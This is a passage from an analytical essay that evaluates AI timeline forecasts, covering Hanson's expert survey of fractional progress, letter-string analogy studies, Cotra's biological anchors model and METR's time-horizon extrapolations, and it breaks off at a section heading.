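In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous Jotto999 from 20 May 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano went through the oldest answers. Christiano thought Hanson's method was making "terrible predictions all over the place".

Christiano was most confident about language. Cardie had estimated 20% progress toward human level, and Christiano thought the following decade had brought much more than another 20%. He wrote that it was becoming difficult to think of any language task on which models did worse than people. If he was even roughly right, the field had already covered well over a third of the distance to human level, which is as far as it would have come by 2026 at Cardie's rate.

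He was less sure about some other fields. He knew of no good measure for computer-assisted training, but suspected that any reasonable one would show far more than 5% progress in ten years. He skipped knowledge representation because he did not know what the term covered. He thought machines were close to or past human level in early vision, but wondered whether Meese's estimate was about how well scientists understand human vision. That seems likely, since Hanson describes Meese as researching early vision processing in humans. If so, his 5% does not measure how well machines see, and it should not count for or against the forecast.

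Christiano was not a neutral judge, because five years earlier he had objected to the method and given a probability of more than 20% that existing machine learning would scale to human-level AI. Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, warned that people can easily explain afterwards why events fit their own view better than the alternative. But Davis did find one prediction Hanson had made in advance, which was that AI would be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models, which learn from ordinary writing, came first.

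### Letter-string analogies

Mitchell's field allows a closer check, because she and Douglas Hofstadter had built Copycat, a program that solves analogies between strings of letters. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change xyz in the same way. The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with its successor, but z has none. A solver who notices that abc begins the alphabet and xyz ends it can reverse the rule, replace the first letter with its predecessor, and answer wyz.

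Christiano tried ten problems of this kind on an OpenAI model, and it missed one. Given that a changes to ab, the model's output for z was zb. Christiano presumed that the intended answer was zy, though zb also fits the rule "add a b". His test was small and had no human comparison. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu ran a larger one, giving letter strings to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem. At Mitchell's rate, the field would have been less than a tenth of the way to human level by then.

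GPT-3 might have done well because its training data contained many similar puzzles. Damian Hodel and Jevin West raised this objection in *Response* (2023) and wrote less familiar versions, on which GPT-3 did worse. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tested the claim in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They invented alphabets by moving between 2 and 20 letters or by using symbols instead of letters. In one, b and u swap places, so u follows a. The prompt shows the whole alphabet, so a solver who understands what a successor is should be able to handle the change.

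The study compared 263 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On simple problems, changing the alphabet sharply lowered the models' scores, while the human scores stayed high. On complicated problems, both did poorly even with the normal alphabet. In puzzles with grids of digits, moving the blank from its usual corner lowered the models' scores but not the people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either.

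Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. The solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people without code, but when it could write and run code to find the positions, its accuracy on 120 problems was not significantly different from theirs.

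Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this and asked the models to name the next or previous letter in each invented alphabet. The answers were mostly right, which weakens the counting explanation, though a model that usually finds one neighbouring letter can still fail on a puzzle that requires several such steps. Who is right may not matter for Hanson's forecast, because he asked how far AI had come, and a program that reaches human accuracy by writing its own code has still reached it. The dispute matters more to researchers who use letter strings to study how people think, since people do not write code to find a letter.

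Newer experiments do not settle the dispute. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found the same decline in Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whose accuracy fell further as the alphabet became less like the usual one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solve successor problems after two examples but find predecessor problems harder. One of them, Gemma, got the letter that had to change right only 24% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. These models are all far from the strongest systems, so their failures are weak evidence about the state of the field, but the successor results show that even small models can now do part of Copycat's task.

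*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents a harder test, in which solvers must recognise how coloured grids resemble something in the real world. The solver sees a few examples and has to complete a new grid. In one puzzle, cells representing ice turn into cold water wherever they touch hot water, and the total number of cells stays the same.

| Solver | Attempts | Correct, with no allowance for slips |
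|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, average | 1 | 58% |
| GPT 5.2 | 12 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 7% |

The models received credit if any of their twelve attempts succeeded, so the ten-point gap between GPT 5.2 and the students understates the difference. Chen and colleagues left each model's reasoning effort at its default, which may explain some of the surprisingly large differences between models of the same period. One author graded every answer. All four models date from late 2025, and their successors may do much better. Chen and colleagues also built a system in which Gemini proposes what a puzzle might depict and GPT writes and corrects the code. It solved 9 of 17 puzzles chosen mostly because the models had found them hard.

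These results are hard to reconcile with 8.5%. AI matches or beats students on the letter-string puzzles that researchers used when Mitchell began, matches people on altered versions if it can run code, and solves many puzzles that are less similar to the originals. Mitchell's rate can be right only if most of the distance to human level lies in something these puzzles don't test.

### Video and grasping

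Judges rated as true 27% of the sentences produced by the video program that impressed Hanson in 2012. His own estimate of the share of the distance covered toward human-level ability was much lower, so he evidently did not equate the two figures. The score has no human baseline. If the judges had also rated sentences written by people in the same batch, without knowing who wrote which, we could say how far the program fell short of human performance.

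Current AI models that accept video would very probably score far above 27% on the same clips. This is a guess based on their general ability, and a fair test would also count what the models leave out, because a program can avoid false sentences by describing only what is obvious. Machine vision still has odd weaknesses. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, all four models did slightly worse when given pictures and a prompt to look for analogies than when given the grids as numbers. They were far behind people on puzzles that involve recognising an animal's shape, such as finding the ears and tail of a cat.

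The slow estimates have the best chance of being right about grasping. At Dollar's rate, robots would have gained at most 0.6 points since 2014. Christiano found progress in grasping hard to measure, but he thought it very hard to argue that the field had come less than 10% further in ten years. A 10% gain over that time would be at least twenty times Dollar's rate. He added that robots might be roughly at human level in simulation. But a simulated hand never wears out, and its programmer decides how slippery and soft each object is, so success in simulation may leave much of Dollar's problem unsolved. Dollar had noticed that progress was speeding up, so he may not have expected the old rate to continue.

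### What success on a test shows

In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson explained why experienced researchers are slow to infer general ability from one success. In the 1960s, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything. Someone who has worked on many problems looks at a program such as AlphaGo and lists the simplifying assumptions that made its task easier. Letter-string problems also make many such assumptions, because Hofstadter proposed them as an idealised version of analogy that researchers could study without the complications of the real world. Success on them may therefore be a small part of what Mitchell meant by human-level analogical reasoning.

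Hanson asked respondents to judge a field as people conceived it twenty years earlier. Under this rule, an optimist cannot redefine analogy as whatever language models do well, and a sceptic cannot discard letter-string puzzles once a machine solves them and count only puzzles from 2026. But a field's conception includes its purpose as well as its problems. If the purpose was to find out how people make analogies, a language model that solves the puzzles by other means has done little to advance it. However, Hanson asked about the distance to human-level abilities, so it is more natural to read his question as being about performance.

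He also gives a historical reason for caution. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a set of expert answers in The Blaze, he recalls reading about impressive AI demonstrations in 1983. He concluded that machines must be near human level and left his physics studies for Silicon Valley, but later learned that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He thinks we misjudge how far machines are from human level because our own minds seem simple to us.

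The history of disappointments is a good reason to discount a feeling of astonishment, but a weaker reason to discount the evidence on language and analogy, which includes comparisons with people on the same problems. It also doesn't show whether human-level AI is near or centuries away, because there would be a long record of earlier disappointments in either case.

Hanson prefers to measure progress by income. He observes that far more income goes to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share is very low and has risen very slowly. He made a bet on a related measure, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than \$1 billion from customers before 2025. The Metaculus question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) resolved as "No". A billion dollars is only about 0.001% of the world economy, so he could lose the bet and still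 be right that AI's share was tiny. But customers found more use for these models than he had expected. A low share is also poor evidence that human-level AI is far off if that share is growing by a large factor each year.

### Hanson's later forecast

The Blaze asked when a machine would match or exceed most people in every learning, reasoning or intellectual domain. Hanson's median estimate was roughly 2150, with wide uncertainty, and he was "pretty sure" that it would not happen within thirty years. The article is undated, but he mentions GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as the systems then in the news, which suggests it was written around 2022.

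His date of 2150 is earlier than his survey implies, since even an answer of 10% in 2012 puts human-level AI in 2192. He bases the date on AI's low and slowly rising share of pay, and does not mention the survey. He also thought brain emulations were a little more likely than language models to reach human level first. Later results on language or analogy therefore test this date less well than they test the survey answers.

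He may have since considered somewhat earlier dates. The notes to an undated interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution list a chapter called "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". The preceding chapter is about a pause in innovation lasting several centuries, so he may have meant that AI must arrive within that time or wait until the pause ends, rather than giving his median estimate.

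### Repeating the survey

Christiano predicted that the same question would now get much higher percentages. AI Impacts describes two surveys of fractional progress, Hanson's and its own from 2016. The 2016 survey put a similar question to different people, mostly in different fields, so it cannot show whether anyone's estimate has changed.

A better test would ask Hanson's respondents about the same fields again, covering both the progress from 1992 to 2012 and the progress since. If someone who said 5% in 2012 now says 2% for the same twenty years, their idea of human level has expanded, and the interviewer can allow for this when reading their answer about the later period. Without the repeated question, a field that had advanced quickly would seem to have made no progress if the respondent's idea of human level had expanded as well.

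They would also need a common scale. The interviewer could list problems from textbooks and conference programmes of the early 1990s and ask what share machines now solve as well as people. Researchers who have left the field should answer too, since some left because machines had solved their problems. For as many of these problems as possible, current systems and people should attempt the same tasks, including altered versions that are unlikely to be in the systems' training data. The organisers would have to decide beforehand whether a system may run code.

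Fifteen people who answer in round numbers cannot distinguish a gain of 3.5 points from a gain of 7, but they can distinguish either from a much larger gain. If their median answer for 2012–2026 were 20 points, progress would have been about three to six times as fast as Hanson estimated. If the median were still about 5 from respondents who knew what language models can do, they could name the problems on the list that remain unsolved, and other people could check whether machines fail at them.

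## Projecting computing power toward the needs of a human-level system

Computing power is easier to measure than a researcher's sense of progress, so many forecasters count arithmetic operations instead. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. He estimated that the brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations per second, then extrapolated the speed of computers to find the year they would match it, a point known as hardware parity. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed this forecast in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and found that Moravec had been almost exactly right about the hardware. Computers reached the projected speed in 2008, two years early, but human-level AI did not follow.

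Moravec may have underestimated the brain's speed, since a later estimate is a hundred times higher. But if computers double in speed every 18 months, they would need only ten more years to reach the higher figure. When Alexander wrote, a Japanese supercomputer could already perform $10^{17}$ operations per second, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it.

With current methods, developers train such a program by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over an enormous number of examples. Moravec's comparison left out this step, which takes far more computing than running the finished program. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a few months on very large computers, while the medium-sized machines that can run it would have needed tens or hundreds of years to train it.

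### The training requirement in Biological Anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive by asking how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, how quickly better algorithms would lower that number, and when somebody could afford the training. TAI is defined by its effects, as AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but it probably requires something close to human-level ability.

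Her main estimates multiply three quantities:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times N$$

$F$ is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience. $H$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the system did well. $N$ is the number of such stretches it has to learn from.

Cotra based her estimate of $F$ on the brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated performs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations per second. The brain has about $10^{15}$ synapses, each passing on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one operation, that gives about $10^{15}$ operations per second, near the middle of Carlsmith's range. Cotra assumed that 2020 designs were ten times less efficient than the brain, so she used $10^{16}$.

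$N$ depends on the number of parameters. Cotra inferred from the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks that a system of this size would have between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ parameters. Her central estimate was $3\times10^{14}$, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. She then used a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, to estimate the amount of training data.

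The horizon $H$ was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A program that answers customers can learn within seconds whether a sentence makes sense, but someone who founds a company may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea. The horizon can also be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra tried a simple model where a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8. In the formula above, that difference changes the requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

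She therefore made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons. The short horizon has a median of 32 seconds, and the resulting requirement corresponds to roughly $3\times10^{13}$ stretches of experience:

$$10^{16} \times 32 \times (3\times10^{13}) \approx 10^{31} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Three other estimates use biology more directly. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second performs about $10^{24}$ by adulthood. Cotra's median for this "lifetime anchor" is a thousand times higher, and she raised it by another factor of ten because she doubted the lowest values. Alexander points out that $10^{24}$ FLOP is barely more than OpenAI used for GPT-3, so if that were enough, someone would soon have built human-level AI by accident.

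The genome anchor assumes a system as fast as the others but with only $7.5\times10^8$ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. It also assumes a horizon of years. Cotra was quite sceptical that researchers could soon design anything so compact, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of times more operations than usual. The evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved.

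| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3\times10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the report that the remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

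Published accounts disagree about the size of the evolution anchor. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's derivation. She assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed about $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, for about $10^{16}$ seconds:

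$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Alexander used this figure in 2022, but his early 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, gives $10^{45}$, which is ten thousand times too large. In 2023 Ahuja and Schmidt re-estimated the anchor and got upper bounds of $2\times10^{40}$ and $6\times10^{40}$, slightly below Cotra's figure. Alexander's error hardly affects the median forecast, because this anchor has a weight of only 10% and would be the last to become affordable. Even $10^{45}$ is far smaller than the $10^{76}$ FLOP implied by extrapolating Hanson's survey.

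### From a requirement to a date

Cotra combined the requirement with three trends, which Alexander summarises. A dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. It had recently been halving every three or four years, but she thought new chips would bring back the faster trend. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach \$1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of a large country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years.

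The medium-horizon anchor requires $3\times10^{34}$ FLOP, which would cost \$300 quadrillion at 2020 prices. If the price per FLOP and the number of FLOP required both halve every 2.5 years, the cost falls to a quarter in that time.

| Year | Cost of the training run | Largest amount anyone would spend |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | \$19 quadrillion | \$1 billion |
| 2030 | \$1.2 quadrillion | \$5.7 billion |
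| 2035 | \$73 trillion | \$32 billion |
| 2040 | \$4.6 trillion | \$180 billion |
| 2045 | \$290 billion | \$420 billion (the 1% limit) |

Somebody could therefore afford the run in about 2044. Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of possible requirements. The probability that transformative AI arrives by a given year is the share of that range that somebody could afford by then. Her model gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) rounds the median to 2050 and also gives a 15% chance by 2036.

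She presented all this tentatively. *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the report, calls the numbers "very much in flux" and asks readers not to share the main graphs in isolation.

Alexander tested how much the result depended on the inputs. He shifted weight between the anchors, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in prices and assumed faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes made little difference. But several of them moved the median in opposite directions, and the fastest algorithmic progress he tried halved the computing requirement every 18 months. Later data suggested a halving in under eight months, and a test like his can't show how sensitive a model is to values nobody tried.

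### The growth rates against later data

If developers use ten times as many operations as before, and their new algorithms need only a third as many for the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Effective compute is measured relative to the algorithms of a base year, here 2020.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research. By Alexander's account, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the successor's growth rates with Epoch's data from the intervening years, and Astral Codex Ten applies the comparison to both models. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close to Epoch's. Their smaller error was leaving out the lengthening of training runs. Their larger error was putting algorithmic progress at about 1.3x a year, compared with Epoch's 3x. With physical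 compute growing 3.6x a year, Epoch's figures give 10.7x annual growth in effective compute (the product of the unrounded rates).

Alexander gives 3.6x as the total that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Suppose that the requirement is twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, at $10^{35}$ FLOP. The wait is then

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years,}$$

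which means 2042 or 2032. Nothing about the target has changed, and the faster growth removes ten years.

The 3.6x needs some caution, because Alexander uses the same number for Epoch's physical compute and for the older models' total. Cotra's forecast did not have a single rate. She expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025, and her rates for later years multiply to only about 2.5x:

$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \approx 2.5.$$

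At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years. If growth continues at 10.7x, her error for the period after 2025 may therefore be larger than Alexander's comparison implies.

Alexander also reports that Davidson's model, with Epoch's numbers, gives AGI in 2030. That result reflects two changes Crox made. The new growth rates moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the effective compute required for it from $10^{36}$ to $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP, because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone would have moved the date to 2032. Together, the changes gave late 2028 in his central scenario and an average of 2030 once he allowed for slower and faster ones. The lower compute requirement, which rests on Crox's judgement, therefore moved the date slightly more than the faster growth did.

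### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each one matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The most efficient one from 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark but had no transformative system on which to measure improvements. She also thought such a system might need advances in vision, language and movement together. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, but warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main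 part of the model.

Measured in orders of magnitude, her adjustment accounts for roughly a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x a year. The other two thirds came from the study itself, whose halving time of 16 months is about 1.7x a year. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, with most of the simple improvements already made. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks and hard ones, and developers of the most advanced systems work on hard ones.

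Two early critics noticed the weakness. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, and remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast came from one paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of improvement. Cotra's model gave a probability of under 10% to what had become the median forecast by 2026. With a range of values for algorithmic progress, it would have given early dates a higher probability.

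A projection made now would still need a wide range. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms improve by about 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. An estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is 16x to 60x. The table combines each rate with Epoch's 3.6x for physical compute.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
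|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3.6x | 22 |
| 3x | 10.7x | 12 |
| 6x | 22x | 9 |
| 16x | 58x | 7 |
| 50x | 180x | 5 |
| 60x | 216x | 5 |

More data may not narrow this range much, because the gain from better algorithms depends on the result one wants to match. Astral Codex Ten reproduces Paul Christiano's comparison of chess programs about twenty years apart. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, a gain of only 1.2x a year. Modern hardware would have saved the team far more, a factor of well over 1,000. But the old software could not match the best programs of 2015 on any realistic computer, so by that measure the gain from algorithms is close to infinite.

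Mark Xu suggests that each algorithm benefits from more computing only up to some limit, and that a new algorithm helps mainly by raising that limit. This is close to Hanson's idea that some algorithms are worth running only on larger machines. If Xu is right, a single yearly multiplier simplifies gains that vary with scale, and forecasters who extrapolate it by twelve orders of magnitude assume that researchers will keep finding algorithms with higher limits.

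### Whether biology can set the target

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether in a December 2021 essay, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. Yudkowsky thinks comparing their operations seems reasonable only because we know much less about how they use computation.

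Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when spaceships will exist. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes that ships will too once they are as large as the Moon. With a slightly adjusted doubling time, the trend in ship length gives 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Ships were growing exponentially, and the calculation is correct, but a ship's size has little to do with whether it can reach space.

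Yudkowsky also objects that developers will reach human-level AI by some new approach, which steady improvement in present algorithms does not describe. He argued that if algorithms had made computing about fifty times more productive since 2006, the methods of 2006 with fifty times the computing should be able to reproduce any result of 2021, which he thought plainly impossible. Christiano's chess comparison supports him on this point, although it also shows how useful the multiplier can be for matching older results.

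A new approach could also need more computing than the old one, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec had expected. Yudkowsky still expected new approaches to save time on balance. In his view, AI training in 2021 resembled evolution, which finds good designs by blind trial, and better methods would make it more like childhood, in which an existing intelligence learns as much as it can from its experience.

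In his 2026 retrospective, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replies that the odd anchors did not matter much. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He adds that AI has so far improved as Cotra assumed, through larger data centres and gradual gains in efficiency, without a change large enough to invalidate the measurements. Yudkowsky's prediction of earlier dates has held up well, which Alexander attributes to rapid progress in the existing approach rather than to a new one replacing it.

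Critics on the forum LessWrong disagreed in February 2026, arguing that averaging several estimates reduces random errors but cannot repair a method that has no connection to the quantity being estimated. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly offset each other and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. If one guess has nothing to do with the answer, the product could be wrong by any amount. Similarly, an economist who included the arrival of aliens in a growth forecast could not restore confidence in it by adding an equally unlikely catastrophe. The critics saw the nematodes as a warning sign, because the computation done by worms that were not ancestors of humans seems irrelevant to how human intelligence arose.

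This is a fair reply to the cancellation argument. The remaining anchor lies near the average because Cotra placed the others around it, so its position doesn't show whether a brain-sized network is the right target. The critics are less convincing about the nematodes, because a deliberately wasteful estimate can still be a useful upper bound.

The same critics thought the new approach had arrived. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by letting models compute for longer while they answer a question. The critics estimated that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had differed by a factor of about a hundred. Alexander knew about the change and considered it too small to upset a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. One of the critics' readers pointed out that if models compute for long enough, their answers become more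 expensive than hiring people, so the gain may be limited. Cotra's formula doesn't include computing done after training, so its benefits have to be counted as algorithmic progress. This could be one reason why recent estimates of that rate are so high and vary so much.

### What the growth rate leaves open

Epoch's data measure how fast effective compute has grown, but not how much of it human-level AI requires. The same growth is compatible with any of Cotra's anchors that developers have not yet reached. The table starts from $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020 and gives the year effective compute reaches each median.

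| Anchor | Growth of 2.5x a year | Growth of 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

Faster growth narrows the range of dates the anchors give from 32 years to 12, so a forecast now depends less on the choice of anchor. The narrower range doesn't show which anchor, if any, is right.

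Alexander finds that the anchors "match nicely" with how much AI has improved since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. But how far AI seems to have to go is an impression, much like the answers Hanson collected, so it cannot confirm a target that forecasters introduced to avoid relying on such impressions.

If effective compute grew by 10.7x a year, it passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but no transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. That counts against the anchor, although a delay between training a system and seeing its effects would weaken the evidence. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems premature, because Cotra's horizon describes the feedback during training, not the length of the tasks the finished system can do, and she thought skills learned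 over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. At Epoch's growth rate, developers also will not reach that anchor's $10^{31}$ FLOP until about 2028.

The higher estimates of algorithmic progress make the target harder to defend. If algorithms had improved by 6x a year since 2020, effective compute would be near $10^{31}$ FLOP in 2026. At 50x a year, it would be above $10^{36}$, beyond the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. In that case, either those requirements were too low or the measured gains are not equivalent to more computing on the tasks that matter. A forecaster who adopts the 50x rate therefore cannot keep the old target and predict an earlier date.

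Holden Karnofsky, who headed Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard, but still found the report valuable for limiting how early or late the date could reasonably be. The evolution anchor suits this purpose best because, as Xu and Shulman argued, engineers are unlikely to need far more computation than evolution did. The bound is not quite firm, because Cotra counted only the computation in nervous systems, not the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

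An upper bound on the computing power required gives a latest date only if growth continues. Crox expected money to become a constraint around 2030, when a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in computing, so slower investment also slows algorithmic progress. If both growth rates halve on a logarithmic scale from 2026, effective compute would grow by about 3.3x a year instead of 10.7x. It would then reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2036 instead of 2031, and the evolution anchor in about 2049 instead of 2037.

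## Projecting the length and difficulty of tasks AI can do

A forecaster who extrapolates computing power still has to guess what a system could do with it. Extrapolating performance itself avoids this guess, but most tests don't last long enough. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems soon reach the top of each benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, found a scale that covers both weak and strong systems. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

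### Time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and AI research tasks. The shortest take a second and the longest about a day. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, several times each. For every system, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

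$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic developed in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If we take the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, $b$ is 1, and the curve gives success rates of 94% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks. These are hours of human work. The system may finish much faster, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

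The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
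|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so both figures in the first row use the original tasks for those models. In the second row, the revision shortened the doubling time by a fifth, although the AI systems were largely the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

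Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them had shortened their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 121 minutes on the revised tasks, and Mythos Preview reached at least 960 minutes (16 hours) about a year later. That is about three doublings in a year, or one every four months. Doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of less than seven hours.

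Suppose that we want to know when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. From 16 hours, this requires

$$\log_2 \frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings.}$$

The table gives the wait in years from spring 2026. It also includes a working year of 2,000 hours and the longer wait for an 80% success rate, which starts from 4 hours.

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At four months | At 196 days |
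|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | 5.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | 9.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software business, extends fitted lines to the same two task lengths. It follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, where measurements are unreliable. This is sensible, but it removes the strongest models, which would be the first to show a change in growth.

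Progress could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that the length of tasks AI can do has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a sizeable share, that spending can grow only as fast as total spending, so the post forecasts slower progress from 2026 or 2027.

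Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks within five years. Many readers took this as a forecast of AGI within five years, but the study does not support that reading, as Second Thoughts complained. An AI that can do a month of programming can't necessarily do a month of every other kind of intellectual work, so a forecaster who uses time horizons still has to choose which tasks, and of what length, would count as human-level AI.

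### How well METR can measure long horizons

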